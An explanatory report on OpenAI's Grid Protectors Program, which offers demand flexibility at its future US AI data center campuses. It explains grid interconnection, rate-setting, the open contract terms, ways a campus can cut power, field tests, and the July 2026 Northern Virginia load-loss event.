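# OpenAI's call for utilities to count data center flexibility in grid planning and connection

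## How a large customer gets power from the US grid

Demand flexibility is a customer's ability to temporarily draw less power from the grid when asked. On 2 November 2026, OpenAI launched the Grid Protectors Program, which offers this flexibility at its future US compute campuses, large AI data center sites that each take electricity as a single customer. OpenAI wants utilities and regulators to treat the offer as a resource they can plan around, much like a power plant. Whether they can depends on how US utilities plan, build and charge for the grid. Most of those practices date from a time when new customers were small and arrived gradually.

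### Power, energy and the hours of highest demand

Power is the rate at which a customer draws electricity, measured in megawatts (MW). Energy is the total drawn over time, measured in megawatt-hours (MWh). A campus that draws 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW), uses 1,000 MWh in an hour and would use 8.76 million MWh if it ran at that level for all 8,760 hours of a year. Household bills charge mostly for energy, but the size of the grid depends on power, because lines, transformers and power plants must be able to handle the most that customers draw at any one time.

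That worst moment, called peak demand, tends to come in extreme weather and last a few hours. A handful of such hours can drive 10 to 20 percent of a region's annual investment in transmission, according to *The United States Needs Data Centers, and Data Centers Need Energy*, a report by the think tank ITIF that argues for building more data centers. ITIF estimates that the US grid runs at about 40 percent of its capacity on average, so it has plenty of spare capacity the rest of the year.

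Suppose the 1,000 MW campus agrees to run at 750 MW for forty hours a year. It gives up 10,000 MWh, roughly a tenth of one percent of its annual energy. If the region's peak falls within those forty hours, the campus adds a quarter less to it. This makes demand flexibility appealing, but it is difficult because someone has to be confident years in advance that the peak will fall within those hours.

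Planners also want some capacity in hand. Capacity means the power that plants, batteries or demand cuts can reliably supply when needed, and the reserve margin is the capacity above the forecast peak, as a percentage of that peak. Take a region with a forecast peak of 10,000 MW and 11,500 MW of capacity, a margin of 15 percent. Add the campus at full power and the peak rises to 11,000 MW, while the margin drops below 5 percent. Getting back to 15 percent takes 1,150 MW of new capacity, which is more than the campus itself draws. (Planners rarely count all of a resource's nominal megawatts toward the total; the share they do count is its capacity credit.)

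*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates data center electricity use from shipments of servers and chips and the power each one draws. US data centers used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh each) in 2024, or 4.7 percent of the country's electricity. The main forecast for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent.

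Spread evenly over the year, 649 TWh is an average of about 74 GW. But data center operators request connections much larger than their average use, because of backup arrangements and maintenance. Smith and colleagues assume that average use is half the connection size, which gives 148 GW of grid connections in 2030. They acknowledge that the real ratio is poorly documented, so the gigawatt figure is less certain than the terawatt-hour one. At 60 percent, the same energy would need only about 124 GW. In one of their alternative scenarios, the servers that answer users' queries are busier than expected, which raises energy use by a fifth but doesn't change the size of the connections.

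### From application to energization

Homes connect to the distribution system, the lower-voltage wires that run from substations to buildings. A campus usually connects to the transmission system, the high-voltage lines that carry power across a region. RMI, a clean-energy nonprofit, puts the dividing line at about 20 MW in its guide *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*. Utilities set different thresholds for a "large load", their term for a customer big enough for special connection rules. Kahrl and Frick (2026) list thresholds from 1 MW at Portland General Electric to 80 MW for lower-voltage connections in New York in *Speed to Power*, another Berkeley Lab report.

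The developer starts by talking to the local utility about a site, a number of megawatts and a date. If the idea looks workable, it files a formal application with technical models and a deposit, and often with proof that it controls the land. Then comes the interconnection study, the engineering analysis of whether the grid can take the new customer safely and what has to be built first. It normally proceeds in stages:

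- The feasibility study gives a rough cost and timeline, largely from engineering judgment.
- The system impact study puts the campus into a computer model of the grid, along with upgrades already on the way, and simulates difficult conditions such as the summer and winter peaks. Where the results would break the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), engineers design a fix.
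- The facilities study turns those fixes into construction-level designs with firmer prices.

The system impact study matters most because it determines what the utility must build and who is responsible for it. *Large Load Reform*, by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, points out that grid operators, the regional bodies that run the transmission system and usually a power market, have historically assumed that customers will draw power whenever they want it. When the study uses that assumption, a campus that would cut back in the worst hours can still trigger upgrades sized for those hours.

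The customer typically pays for all the equipment that serves only its campus, such as breakers, transformers, and a line to the nearest substation. The study may also show a need for network upgrades, which strengthen the wider system and can be far from the site. Utilities usually spread the cost of those upgrades across many customers, but in some cases the new customer pays for them.

After the studies, the customer decides whether to sign an interconnection agreement, which sets out who builds what, when, and who pays. It often has to post substantial financial security at this stage. It also needs a contract for the electricity itself, usually an electric service agreement with the utility. After construction and testing, the campus is energized and can start to draw power. It may take years more to reach its full demand.

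Many developers go through a less orderly process than this one. In *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads*, a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, Thomas and Matevosyan (2026) found a complete process in only a minority of places. They write that most current procedures were designed for loads under 50 to 100 MW.

In mid-2026, Majkut and colleagues put the wait for a grid connection at up to seven years in some regions. Kahrl and Frick cite the timetable of one Midwestern transmission owner, American Transmission Company, which suggests why the wait can be so long. The company expects planning and studies to take 6 to 18 months, and construction to take another 18 to 60 months if the connection needs a line extension. At the slow end, the total is six and a half years. Construction takes up more than three-quarters of that, so faster studies alone would not remove most of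 the wait. The data center itself takes two or three years to build.

Speculative requests make the queues longer. Developers who don't know how long a connection will take or what it will cost sometimes file several applications for one facility. In March 2026 the Texas queue held more than 410 GW of large loads, well over twice the connection capacity that Smith and colleagues project for all US data centers in 2030. Much of what is in that queue will never be built, but engineers still have to process the requests.

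### Too few plants, or too little room on the wires

A region may not have enough generating capacity to serve everyone at peak demand. US power projects that came online in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a connection to operating commercially, according to Berkeley Lab figures reported in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Or the region may have spare generating capacity, but the lines and substations near the campus are full. New transmission can take about ten years to plan, permit and build, according to timelines reproduced by Thomas and Matevosyan.

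The interconnection study is mainly a check for problems on the wires that deliver power. RMI says the process does not assess whether there is enough generation, but Kahrl and Frick say some studies do. Where the study doesn't cover generation, utilities handle it through long-term resource plans or power markets, so a data center campus can pass its study even if no one has the generating capacity to serve it.

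Where and when a data center must cut demand to help the grid depends on what is in short supply. If the region has too few power plants, a cut at the regional peak helps wherever the data center is, as long as the lines can carry the freed power to the customers who need it. If the problem is a single substation, only cuts by customers whose demand adds to its load will help, and they may be needed at different hours from the regional peak. For example, a storm that knocks out a neighboring line can overload the substation on a mild afternoon.

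### Who decides

The local utility takes the request, usually runs or arranges the studies, and signs a contract with the customer. In much of the country it is also "vertically integrated", meaning it owns power plants as well as wires and must secure enough generation for everyone in its territory. Elsewhere the utility owns only the wires, and other companies generate the power.

A state utility commission regulates what investor-owned utilities charge retail customers and reviews many of their investments. Most large loads are retail customers, so the commission usually helps set the terms for a data center campus to buy power. City-owned utilities and member-owned cooperatives answer mainly to local governments or their own boards.

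Some regions have a grid operator, such as PJM, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. The operator plans the regional transmission system and checks whether the region has enough capacity. It may also review the utility's connection study or do its own. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, which are sales of power for resale. It does not set retail rates. FERC has standard procedures for connecting generators, but as of early 2026 it had declined to write equivalent ones for large loads, and the extent of its authority over those loads is disputed.

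According to Majkut and colleagues, six grid operators under FERC's authority serve nearly two-thirds of US electricity load. Texas has its own operator, ERCOT, which is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. Most of the West outside California has no grid operator of this kind. Neither does most of the Southeast, including the territory of Georgia Power, whose contract OpenAI presents as its model. A utility in these regions can make decisions faster because it coordinates generation, transmission and customer service itself. But there is no regional capacity market to price a promised cut in demand, so the cut's value depends on what the utility will offer and the state commission will accept.

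### Firm service, non-firm service and demand response

Large customers typically get firm service, which means they can count on power except in emergencies. Under Kahrl and Frick's definition, the utility works out how much generation, transmission and distribution capacity it needs to meet the customer's expected demand in all hours, builds whatever is missing, and charges the cost to the new customer or to all customers.

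Non-firm service lets the utility or grid operator curtail, or reduce, the customer's power under stated conditions. The arrangement can be permanent or provisional, ending when the upgrades are finished. Generators have long had formal options of this kind, which are mostly unavailable to loads but starting to be offered to them. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that data centers may have to choose between waiting years for full service and accepting a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained.

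On-site generators can make non-firm service easier for a campus to accept. Kahrl and Frick give the example of a 300 MW load with 250 MW of generation on site. The customer might be willing to accept curtailment of the remaining 50 MW. But if planners count on the generators and the generators fail, the campus could suddenly draw far more than 50 MW from the grid, putting other customers at risk.

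Demand response is a program or contract under which a customer cuts its power use when called on, usually for payment. The customer can take part while keeping firm service. Kahrl and Frick note that planners may leave a non-firm load out of the forecasts they use to decide how much generation and transmission the region needs. A demand response customer with firm service normally stays in the demand forecast, and planners must decide separately how far to rely on its cut. A utility might therefore build quite different amounts of equipment to serve two campuses that can make the same cut.

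### How rates pay for the grid

A regulated utility cannot simply charge what the market will bear. The commission sets its rates to recover a total that, in simplified form, is

annual revenue = operating costs + taxes + depreciation + (allowed return × value of assets not yet depreciated).

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations, depreciates them over 40 years and earns an allowed return of 7 percent. In the first year it needs $25 million for depreciation and $70 million for the return, before taxes and upkeep. Ratepayers, meaning everyone who pays the utility's regulated rates, pay this through their bills. They also pay for network upgrades, but those costs are divided twice first. FERC-approved methods divide transmission costs among utilities, and state-approved methods then divide each utility's share among homes, businesses and industry.

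The equipment still has to be paid for if the campus arrives late or never opens, which is one reason utilities now ask data center developers for more money up front. The formula also gives an investor-owned utility mixed incentives on flexibility. If planners can count on a large new customer to cut its power use, the utility may be able to connect that customer sooner. But if the cut also removes the need for the $1 billion of equipment, the utility's shareholders lose the return they would have earned on it.

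## What OpenAI asked for in November 2026

OpenAI launched the program with a post, *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program*, on 2 November 2026, the day before US midterm elections in which data centers were a campaign issue. Democrats won both houses of Congress after backing curbs on data center construction, and voters approved dozens of ballot measures to limit AI infrastructure, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (2026). OpenAI had its own reasons to care about public opinion, since it had mostly relied on data centers that other companies owned and was now starting to develop campuses itself.

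### The offer and the request

OpenAI says it will work with utilities, regulators and policymakers on ways for its future campuses to use less power when the grid is under strain, such as during a cold snap or a heat wave. It wants campus flexibility to be "a resource that utilities can call on when communities need it most". The first case is a planned campus in Effingham County, Georgia, where OpenAI's agreement with Georgia Power includes up to 1,000 MW of demand response.

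According to the post, each negotiation should settle "how much demand can be reduced, how quickly and for how long" (quoted in Geman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts*). These terms will differ by campus, and OpenAI plans to announce them as it finalizes each arrangement.

If a campus offers to cut 250 MW but needs a day's notice, the utility can use the cut during a forecast heat wave but not when a storm takes out a line. If the campus can hold the cut for only two hours, most of a five-hour peak goes uncovered. Utilities differ in which of these problems they have, so it makes sense to settle the numbers locally. But a planner also needs to know how often the utility can ask for the cut, which isn't among the three numbers in that sentence.

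Grid operators can use a cut in a data center's power use on the day even if nobody counted on it beforehand, but planners can leave out a power plant or a line only if they trust, years ahead, that the cut will come. An agreement on the size, speed and duration of cuts would help both groups, but it wouldn't oblige planners to build any less.

Three days later, OpenAI published *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, which contains a set of commitments to host communities and a policy blueprint. According to Deutscher, OpenAI wants lawmakers to require data center developers to cover their electricity costs, and to limit developers' use of non-disclosure agreements. It wants incentives, rather than a requirement, for cutting power use at times of peak stress. Some lawmakers may prefer to make flexibility compulsory too. Geman points to a Senate permitting bill that would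 explicitly let states make limits on a data center's power use a condition of grid service.

Geman reports that the program covers only the campuses that OpenAI develops itself. It therefore leaves out data centers that run OpenAI's models but belong to other companies. The 5 November promise to cover electricity costs is similarly limited to future US campuses that OpenAI owns and operates, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). For other campuses, OpenAI proposed industry rules that would protect residents regardless of who builds them.

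OpenAI also concedes that flexibility cannot replace investment in new energy supply and transmission, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid* (2026). A campus that cuts its demand by a quarter when the grid is most strained still needs the other three-quarters generated and delivered to the site. Flexibility also doesn't help if the utility builds equipment for a campus that never opens. For that risk, OpenAI points to long-term contracts and financial assurances, which can protect other customers if a project is delayed, scaled back or canceled.

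### How the position developed

OpenAI had argued for flexibility to FERC eleven months earlier. In October 2025 the commission invited comments on a Department of Energy proposal about connecting large loads. On 5 December OpenAI (2025) filed four pages of reply comments, signed by Keith Heyde, its director of industrial compute.

Much of that filing concerns competition with China and the risk of losing ground because of slow grid connections. OpenAI also introduced a "Grid Flexibility Initiative", which it was seeking to deploy "where possible". It argued that AI data centers could support the grid in extreme heat or cold if developers paired them with generation, flexible loads and demand response. It added that cutting power use at peak times could reduce how much new infrastructure the grid needs.

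OpenAI also criticized planning practice, writing that flexibility could unlock substantial capacity now constrained by "outdated peak-demand planning." Majkut and colleagues made a similar complaint about the assumptions behind connection studies. In support, OpenAI cited two papers from 2025, one by Steven Nadel for the energy-efficiency group ACEEE and one by Christopher Knittel, Juan Ramon Senga and Shen Wang at MIT. The MIT paper is subtitled *Lower Costs, Higher Emissions?*, but OpenAI discussed only the lower costs and not the higher emissions.

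The company then asked FERC for reforms that would make connections faster and more predictable while keeping the grid reliable. It wanted consistent timelines and a framework that allowed for flexibility and for generation and storage next to the load. It also wanted the framework to be one that "aligns cost responsibility with national infrastructure benefits". This phrase is vague, but it could mean that if the whole country benefits from AI infrastructure, the whole country should help pay for the grid that supports it.

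By late January 2026, OpenAI had promised in its Stargate Community plan that all the planned campuses in Stargate, its program of very large AI data centers, would "pay their own way" on energy. They could fund new generation, transmission and storage, or cover the extra grid upgrades they required, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). OpenAI also said it would run the campuses as flexible loads that use less power at peak times.

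TechRepublic's *OpenAI Says Stargate Data Centers Won't Raise Local Power Bills* called this pledge deliberately narrow. OpenAI promised only that its campuses would not raise other people's electricity prices, not that AI would be cheap or that its energy demand would stop growing. The methods it described mostly kept the campuses separate from other customers, through dedicated generation and storage, custom arrangements with utilities, and special rates in some regions. In November OpenAI went further and presented its campuses as a benefit to those customers. As Geman summarizes the argument, steady AI demand spreads the cost of the grid over more electricity sales, and flexibility curbs that demand when the grid is busy.

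The 5 November cost commitment is more narrowly worded than January's, although Deutscher describes it as a repeat. January's pledge was for all planned Stargate campuses, and November's is for future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. OpenAI has partners in Stargate, so the two groups of sites may not be the same.

According to Geman, OpenAI presents the Grid Protectors Program as a step from aspirational commitments to a practical framework. That description is fair for Georgia. In December 2025, OpenAI told FERC that one unnamed hub would come with at least $175 million of regional infrastructure upgrades, but it did not say how many megawatts of demand could be cut, for how many hours, or with how much notice. It now has a named campus, a named utility and a maximum number of megawatts. Outside Georgia, the program is still a promise to negotiate, and the qualifier "where possible"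 applies about as much as it did in 2025.

### The end of "five nines"

Data center operators have traditionally been reluctant to cut their power use because they sell reliability. The industry refers to "five nines", meaning a data center must be available 99.999 percent of the time, which allows a little over five minutes of downtime a year.

John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that he doesn't think anyone still defends the standard. About a year earlier, he said, staff from another hyperscaler, one of the companies that run the very largest data centers, were "defending the five nines" in a meeting he attended. He attributed the change to new thinking in the industry, better technology and feedback from communities.

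This is one executive's impression, and he works for a company that wants credit for being flexible, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's attitude than of anyone else's. It also matters less than it might seem, because a campus can cut its demand on the grid without reducing its availability. If it switches to batteries during a heat wave, it can keep every computer running, so it could meet five nines and still offer flexibility. The standard conflicts with flexibility when a campus has no other source of power and must slow or stop some of its computing. If OpenAI is willing to do that, it can offer deeper and longer cuts than its batteries alone would allow.

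### What the program leaves open

For campuses after Georgia, the announcement leaves most of the terms that a utility would want in a contract to later talks:

- How many hours a year the utility can call for cuts. Four hundred hours at 250 MW would take 100,000 MWh away from a 1,000 MW campus, a little over one percent of what it could use in a year.
- The notice period and the length of each cut. OpenAI names both as things to agree on but has set no minimum.
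- The penalty if the campus keeps running. Suppose its computing earns $5,000 for each megawatt-hour and the penalty is $2,000. Ignoring the call would then be the profitable choice, and the temptation would be strongest when many people were using the service.
- How anyone checks the cut, and against what starting point. If a campus with a 1,000 MW connection typically draws half of that, as Smith and colleagues assume, a promise to stay below 750 MW would change nothing on an ordinary day. A promise to drop 250 MW from whatever it is drawing would give real relief.

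It is also unclear what OpenAI expects in return. According to Deutscher, its blueprint calls for incentives, which could mean a payment for each cut, a lower rate or an earlier connection date. Jowi Morales wrote in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* that the program would let data centers connect sooner instead of waiting for more power sources to come online. That would fit what OpenAI asked of FERC in 2025. But neither Geman nor Newsroom America reports that OpenAI requested a particular payment or a faster place in the queue, so it would be wrong to treat either benefit as a stated condition of the offer.

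OpenAI's promise to cover its own costs gives it another motive. If it pays for every upgrade its campus requires, it saves money whenever a utility accepts a cut in demand instead of an upgrade. Other customers can gain too, but only if the campus actually cuts its demand. If it doesn't, they share the consequences of a grid that the utility built too small.

The energy publication Latitude Media questioned the program's real reach, according to *OpenAI veut des centres de données capables de lever le pied*, an unsigned French article from AtmoGreen Studio. The article says that reach will depend on the contracts OpenAI signs and on whether its campuses comply in a crisis. AtmoGreen Studio also stresses that the Georgia megawatts are planned capacity, not cuts already achieved, and wants the results measured, verified and published.

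OpenAI is not the only company without standard terms. *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported in June that, according to experts, data center companies wanted to get online and utilities wanted to connect them, but both were still looking for common operating guidelines. Without them, each campus agreement starts mostly from scratch. This lets a utility fit the terms to its own grid, but it requires more negotiation and makes promises hard to compare.

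### What other AI companies have promised

Google signed flexibility agreements before OpenAI did. In August 2025 it announced demand response agreements with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to cut or shift its machine-learning work when the grid is strained. In September 2026 Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and Emerald AI, whose software adjusts the power use of data centers, launched a consortium for flexible data centers. OpenAI's program stands out mainly for the size of the Georgia figure and the ambition to make flexibility "a core part of how we build and operate future campuses".

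Promises to pay are more common than promises of flexibility. Microsoft made one in January 2026, shortly before OpenAI's Stargate plan, and Deutscher notes that Anthropic followed in February. On the day OpenAI published its blueprint, Google pledged to cover the full electricity costs of a planned $17 billion data center in Wyoming and to finance the related grid upgrades. A utility can check a promise to pay against its invoices, but it can check a promise of flexibility only when the grid is under strain or in a test that simulates those conditions.

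## How a compute campus cuts its power use

A campus can take less power from the grid by doing less computing on site, or by running the same computers on its own batteries and generators. It can also save a little on cooling. The utility's meter shows a drop in every case, but the costs to the operator are very different. Rough figures for the main methods, which vary a lot between sites, are:

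| Method | Time to take effect | Depth | Duration | Does computing fall? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping chip power | Seconds | 10–30% of chip power | Hours | Yes, usually by less than power | Slower jobs |
| Pausing training | Seconds to minutes | Most of the run's power | Hours | Yes, it stops | Idle chips |
| Delaying batch jobs | Seconds to minutes | Depends on the share of batch work | Hours to a day | Yes, until later | Late results |
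| Moving user requests | Minutes | Depends on spare chips elsewhere | Hours | On site, yes; overall, no | Spare capacity in another region |
| Adjusting cooling | Minutes | A few percent of campus power | Under an hour, or several with cold-water storage | No | Risk of overheating |
| Discharging batteries | Under a second | Up to the battery's power rating | Usually 2–4 hours | No | Buying the battery |
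| Running on-site generators | Seconds to minutes | Up to the whole campus | As long as fuel and air permits allow | No | Fuel and pollution controls |

### Slowing, pausing or moving the work

Most of the power at an AI campus goes to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the calculations. The mildest way to save power is to cap how much each GPU may draw. The chip then lowers its clock speed and voltage. The power it uses for calculation is roughly proportional to

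voltage² × clock speed.

A slower chip can run at a lower voltage, so power falls faster than speed. If voltage fell in step with clock speed, running 10 percent slower would cut the power used for switching by 27 percent. Real chips save less, because they need a minimum voltage and some power leaks away at any speed.

In *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025), Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues measured how power caps affected throughput, the amount of work done per second, on a GPU cluster in Phoenix. Mild caps reduced throughput slightly, and tighter caps reduced it progressively more. Under mid-range caps, training a model from scratch slowed more than fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) or answering queries.

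Pausing a job saves more power per chip than slowing it, but stops the work. How easily an operator can do this depends on whether the chips are training a model or serving users. In each training step, thousands of GPUs process separate slices of the data, then exchange results so that every copy of the model gets the same update. All of them must finish before the next step starts, so slowing a tenth of them makes the rest wait and slows the whole run. It makes more sense to slow them all equally or stop the run.

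Before stopping, the software saves a checkpoint containing the model's parameters (the numbers it has learned), the running averages that the training method keeps for each parameter, and its place in the training data. In a common setup, that takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Storage that writes 200 gigabytes a second would save that in 70 seconds. To restart, the GPUs load the checkpoint and continue from the same step. A campus that has to stop without warning loses the work done since the last checkpoint, which averages 15 minutes' worth if it saves every half hour.

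Colangelo and colleagues treat this overhead as negligible, because training runs last for days or weeks and grid events are rare. That seems reasonable, although their largest model had only 13 billion parameters, so its checkpoints were tiny by comparison.

No user is waiting for the next step of a training run, but when a data center serves users, which is called inference, requests arrive at any time and people notice a delay of a few seconds. Some requests can wait, such as a batch of documents to classify by the next morning. If the GPUs have free hours later, the delayed work just finishes later, but if they are always busy, each delayed job displaces another and the lost computing can't be recovered.

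The operator can also send user requests to another data center. A load balancer, the software that distributes requests among sites, sends fewer to the constrained campus and more to one with spare GPUs that have the same model loaded. The main expense is the spare GPUs, which someone has to buy and leave partly idle the rest of the time.

### Cooling, batteries and generators

Cooling offers only a small saving. If it takes 15 percent of a 1,000 MW campus's power, cutting it by a fifth and letting temperatures rise saves 30 MW. Densely packed AI chips heat up quickly, so the saving may not last long unless the site has stored chilled water. If the chips get too hot, they slow down automatically and computing falls. When the operator slows the chips deliberately, they produce less heat, which cuts cooling power without these risks.

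Most data centers already have batteries in their uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), which keep computers running when grid power fails. But according to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, these batteries are meant to cover a short disturbance or the time it takes to start a backup generator. They can't power a campus through a three-hour peak. To sustain a 300 MW cut for that long, the operator would need a separate battery that can deliver 900 MWh. That battery then has to recharge, which adds to demand and means it may not be ready if the utility asks for another cut that evening.

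In Michigan, OpenAI's partners are financing battery storage alongside the existing resources of the utility DTE Energy, The Energy Mag reported. How planners should treat a battery depends on which side of the campus's meter it is on. A battery behind the meter reduces the power the campus draws from the grid. One on the utility's side can help just as much at the peak, but it adds supply rather than reducing the campus's demand.

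Backup generators, usually diesel, can often run the whole site, but air permits limit how much operators can run them. Long-standing Environmental Protection Agency rules set no time limit for emergency engines during a real outage. Outside emergencies, they allow 100 hours a year, mainly for testing and maintenance. Up to 50 of those hours can go to other uses, but with narrow exceptions these can't include peak shaving or earning money from demand response. State permits can be stricter. An operator that wants to offer its generators as flexibility would normally need to permit them as non-emergency engines, which must meet tighter pollution standards.

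### What lost computing costs

GPUs lose value every month whether or not they run, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Suppose a 1,000 MW campus costs $40 billion, mostly for chips, and the operator writes it off over five years. The write-off comes to $8 billion a year, or about $913,000 an hour.

Now suppose the campus cuts its power by 30 percent for 50 hours a year, and computing falls in proportion:

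energy not used = 300 MW × 50 hours = 15,000 MWh

computing lost = 30% × 50 hours = 15 hours of the whole campus.

Fifteen hours is 0.17 percent of the year. Leaving the equipment idle for that long costs $13.7 million, or a little over $900 for each megawatt-hour cut. At $60 per MWh, the campus saves only $900,000 on electricity. Operators would rarely stop computing because of high power prices alone, since the price would have to rise about fifteenfold for the savings to cover the cost of idle equipment.

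The loss depends on how the campus cuts power and how much the computing earns. If power caps achieve the full 30 percent cut and slow the work by 15 percent, the loss halves to about $7 million. If the operator pauses jobs instead, and idle servers still draw a fifth of their usual power, it has to pause 37.5 percent of the jobs and loses about $17 million. If the computing would have earned $5,000 per MWh, the campus gives up $75 million in revenue.

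Diesel would be cheaper for a campus that already has generators. At about $300 per MWh for fuel, replacing 15,000 MWh costs $4.5 million, so the campus has a strong incentive to run its generators wherever permits allow. A 900 MWh battery at $250 per kilowatt-hour would cost $225 million, or $15 million a year over 15 years before financing. On these assumptions, that is close to the cost of the lost computing. The battery becomes the better deal if the utility asks for cuts more often, if the computing is worth more, or if the campus can also earn money from the battery between events.

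### Field tests

The best-known test took place in Phoenix in May 2025. The software company Emerald AI ran it on 256 GPUs in a commercial Oracle data center, with partners including Oracle, Nvidia, the utility Salt River Project and EPRI, an electricity industry research institute. On two days, when demand peaked at two local utilities, Emerald AI's software had to cut the cluster's power to 25 percent below its average and hold it there for three hours. It had to ramp down over 15 minutes and back up over another 15, without a surge above the earlier level as delayed work caught up. According to Colangelo and colleagues, the software met those requirements on both days.

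Each job was labeled with the slowdown its user would accept over three to six hours: 0, 10, 25 or 50 percent. Colangelo and colleagues report that across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its limit and the software met every power target. In one mix of jobs, queries that the software was not allowed to slow took up 14 of the 32 servers. If all the servers drew equal power, the other 18 would have had to cut their power use by 44 percent to reduce the total by 25 percent. A campus that mostly serves live users would have an even smaller share of servers it could slow.

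The conditions were favorable. The team had measured beforehand how each job responded to less power. It also measured power at the GPUs rather than at a utility meter, so the 25 percent figure leaves out cooling, networking and losses in the electrical equipment. The 256 GPUs draw about 0.1 MW at their rated 400 watts each, around a ten-thousandth of the power a gigawatt campus uses.

*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo et al., 2026) describes a harder test in London, which ran for five days on a 130 kW cluster with 96 newer GPUs. This time the software didn't know when jobs would arrive or finish. EPRI and the grid company National Grid sent 22 requests, some without warning, using scenarios built with EPRI's scheme for classifying flexible loads. One replayed the surge in demand when British football viewers switch on their kettles at a break in the match. Another replayed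 a sudden loss of generation linked to a 2019 lightning strike, and the cluster cut its power by about 30 percent within 40 seconds. In other runs, the cluster cut its power by 40 percent in about a minute, or held cuts of 10 to 40 percent for two to ten hours.

The cluster met all of its 200-plus power targets, and the highest-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed because the cuts fell on lower-priority ones. But the workloads Williams and colleagues list for London are fine-tuning, training and batch jobs, so the test is weaker evidence for a campus busy serving live users.

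A separate test of user requests used two Oracle clusters of 80 GPUs and 60 kW each, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. During a three-hour power limit in Ashburn, the load balancer sent some requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW. The average wait for the start of an answer in Ashburn grew by about 30 milliseconds, which few people would notice. A benchmarking tool generated the requests, although the paper's introduction describes the shift as 10 percent of "live inference traffic".

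Moving requests from Ashburn to Chicago could relieve a crowded power line in Virginia. It wouldn't help if PJM were short of power plants, because both cities are in PJM's region and the move wouldn't reduce the region's total demand.

The 2026 tests were faster and longer than the one in Phoenix, but hardly bigger. The London cluster was less than a seven-thousandth of a gigawatt. A larger campus might cut power more easily because it has more jobs it could pause, but it might struggle if one huge training run fills most of the site and leaves little low-priority work. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that large sites will also have to coordinate computing with cooling and electrical systems. Emerald AI employs many of the researchers who wrote the two papers and has a commercial interest in the results, although utilities or grid companies helped to set the targets in Phoenix and London.

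### Measuring a cut

Suppose a utility asks a campus for 250 MW. One way to check the response is to estimate a baseline, which is what the campus would have drawn without the request. Programs commonly average the same hours on recent ordinary days and then calculate

cut = baseline − metered power.

Measuring a cut against average power use on baseline days works tolerably for an office building, whose use follows the weather and working hours, but a campus's use depends on which jobs the operator schedules. If a campus averaged 800 MW on the baseline days and a training run happened to end the night before the event, it might draw 600 MW and get credit for a 200 MW cut without doing anything.

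An operator can also raise the baseline on purpose, such as by running low-value jobs on the days used to set it. FERC staff alleged that Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, did something similar by turning down its own generator during the baseline period, so that returning to normal operation looked like a cut in power use. The mill settled the case in 2013. A compute campus could inflate its baseline even more easily because it can add or remove hundreds of megawatts with software.

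The alternative is a firm ceiling, where the campus agrees to draw no more than 750 MW when called. The utility only has to read the meter to check compliance, and planners know the most the campus will draw in the worst hour. But the call brings no immediate relief if the campus is already below the ceiling. Developers can game a ceiling too, by requesting a larger connection than they need. A campus that will never use more than 750 MW could ask for 1,000 MW and offer the difference as flexibility.

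*Power Access for AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the grid operator needn't care whether software, batteries or generators produce the cut, as long as it is predictable and telemetry can verify it. The telemetry has to be fast enough for the service it verifies. In London, the rack meters reported every 20 seconds or every minute, which is often enough for a three-hour peak but too slow to show what a campus does in the first second after a grid fault.

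### When large loads disappear suddenly

A utility can get a large cut in power use by calling one data center. Williamson of Indiana Michigan Power told E&E News, in *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid*, that the utility's demand response agreement gives it "a single place to go" when the grid is stressed. But concentrating so much demand in a few places is dangerous when that demand drops without a request.

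On the morning of 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data center load in Northern Virginia left the grid within two minutes. It was the largest such event PJM has experienced, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation that includes preliminary findings from the utility Dominion. A wire on a 230 kV line had pulled free from its fitting, causing a fault. Protective equipment cut off the fault within about a twentieth of a second, as designed, but automatic switches then tried several times to re-energize the line, and each attempt caused another fault.

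A fault makes the voltage dip across the surrounding area. UPS systems then move computers to battery power, and some count the dips and switch the site to its generators after several in quick succession. Nearby data centers often have similar settings, so they tend to stop drawing grid power together. In Virginia, the first wave removed 2,970 MW of demand. This made the voltage rise too high, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. (Dominion's figures for the two waves add up to slightly more than its total.) Grid frequency, normally 60 Hz, reached 60.092 Hz. PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the data centers returned to grid power within half an hour.

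PJM reported no significant effects on reliability, but the chair of its Operating Committee, Emanuel Bernabeu, said that the data centers "should not disconnect from the grid" after a fault of this kind and were too sensitive to voltage. Earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, each involved about 1,500 MW. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that such drops happen in seconds and leave operators little or no room to respond. It raises the same concern about oscillations, which are rapid swings in power. Training can cause them when thousands of GPUs calculate together and then pause together to exchange results.

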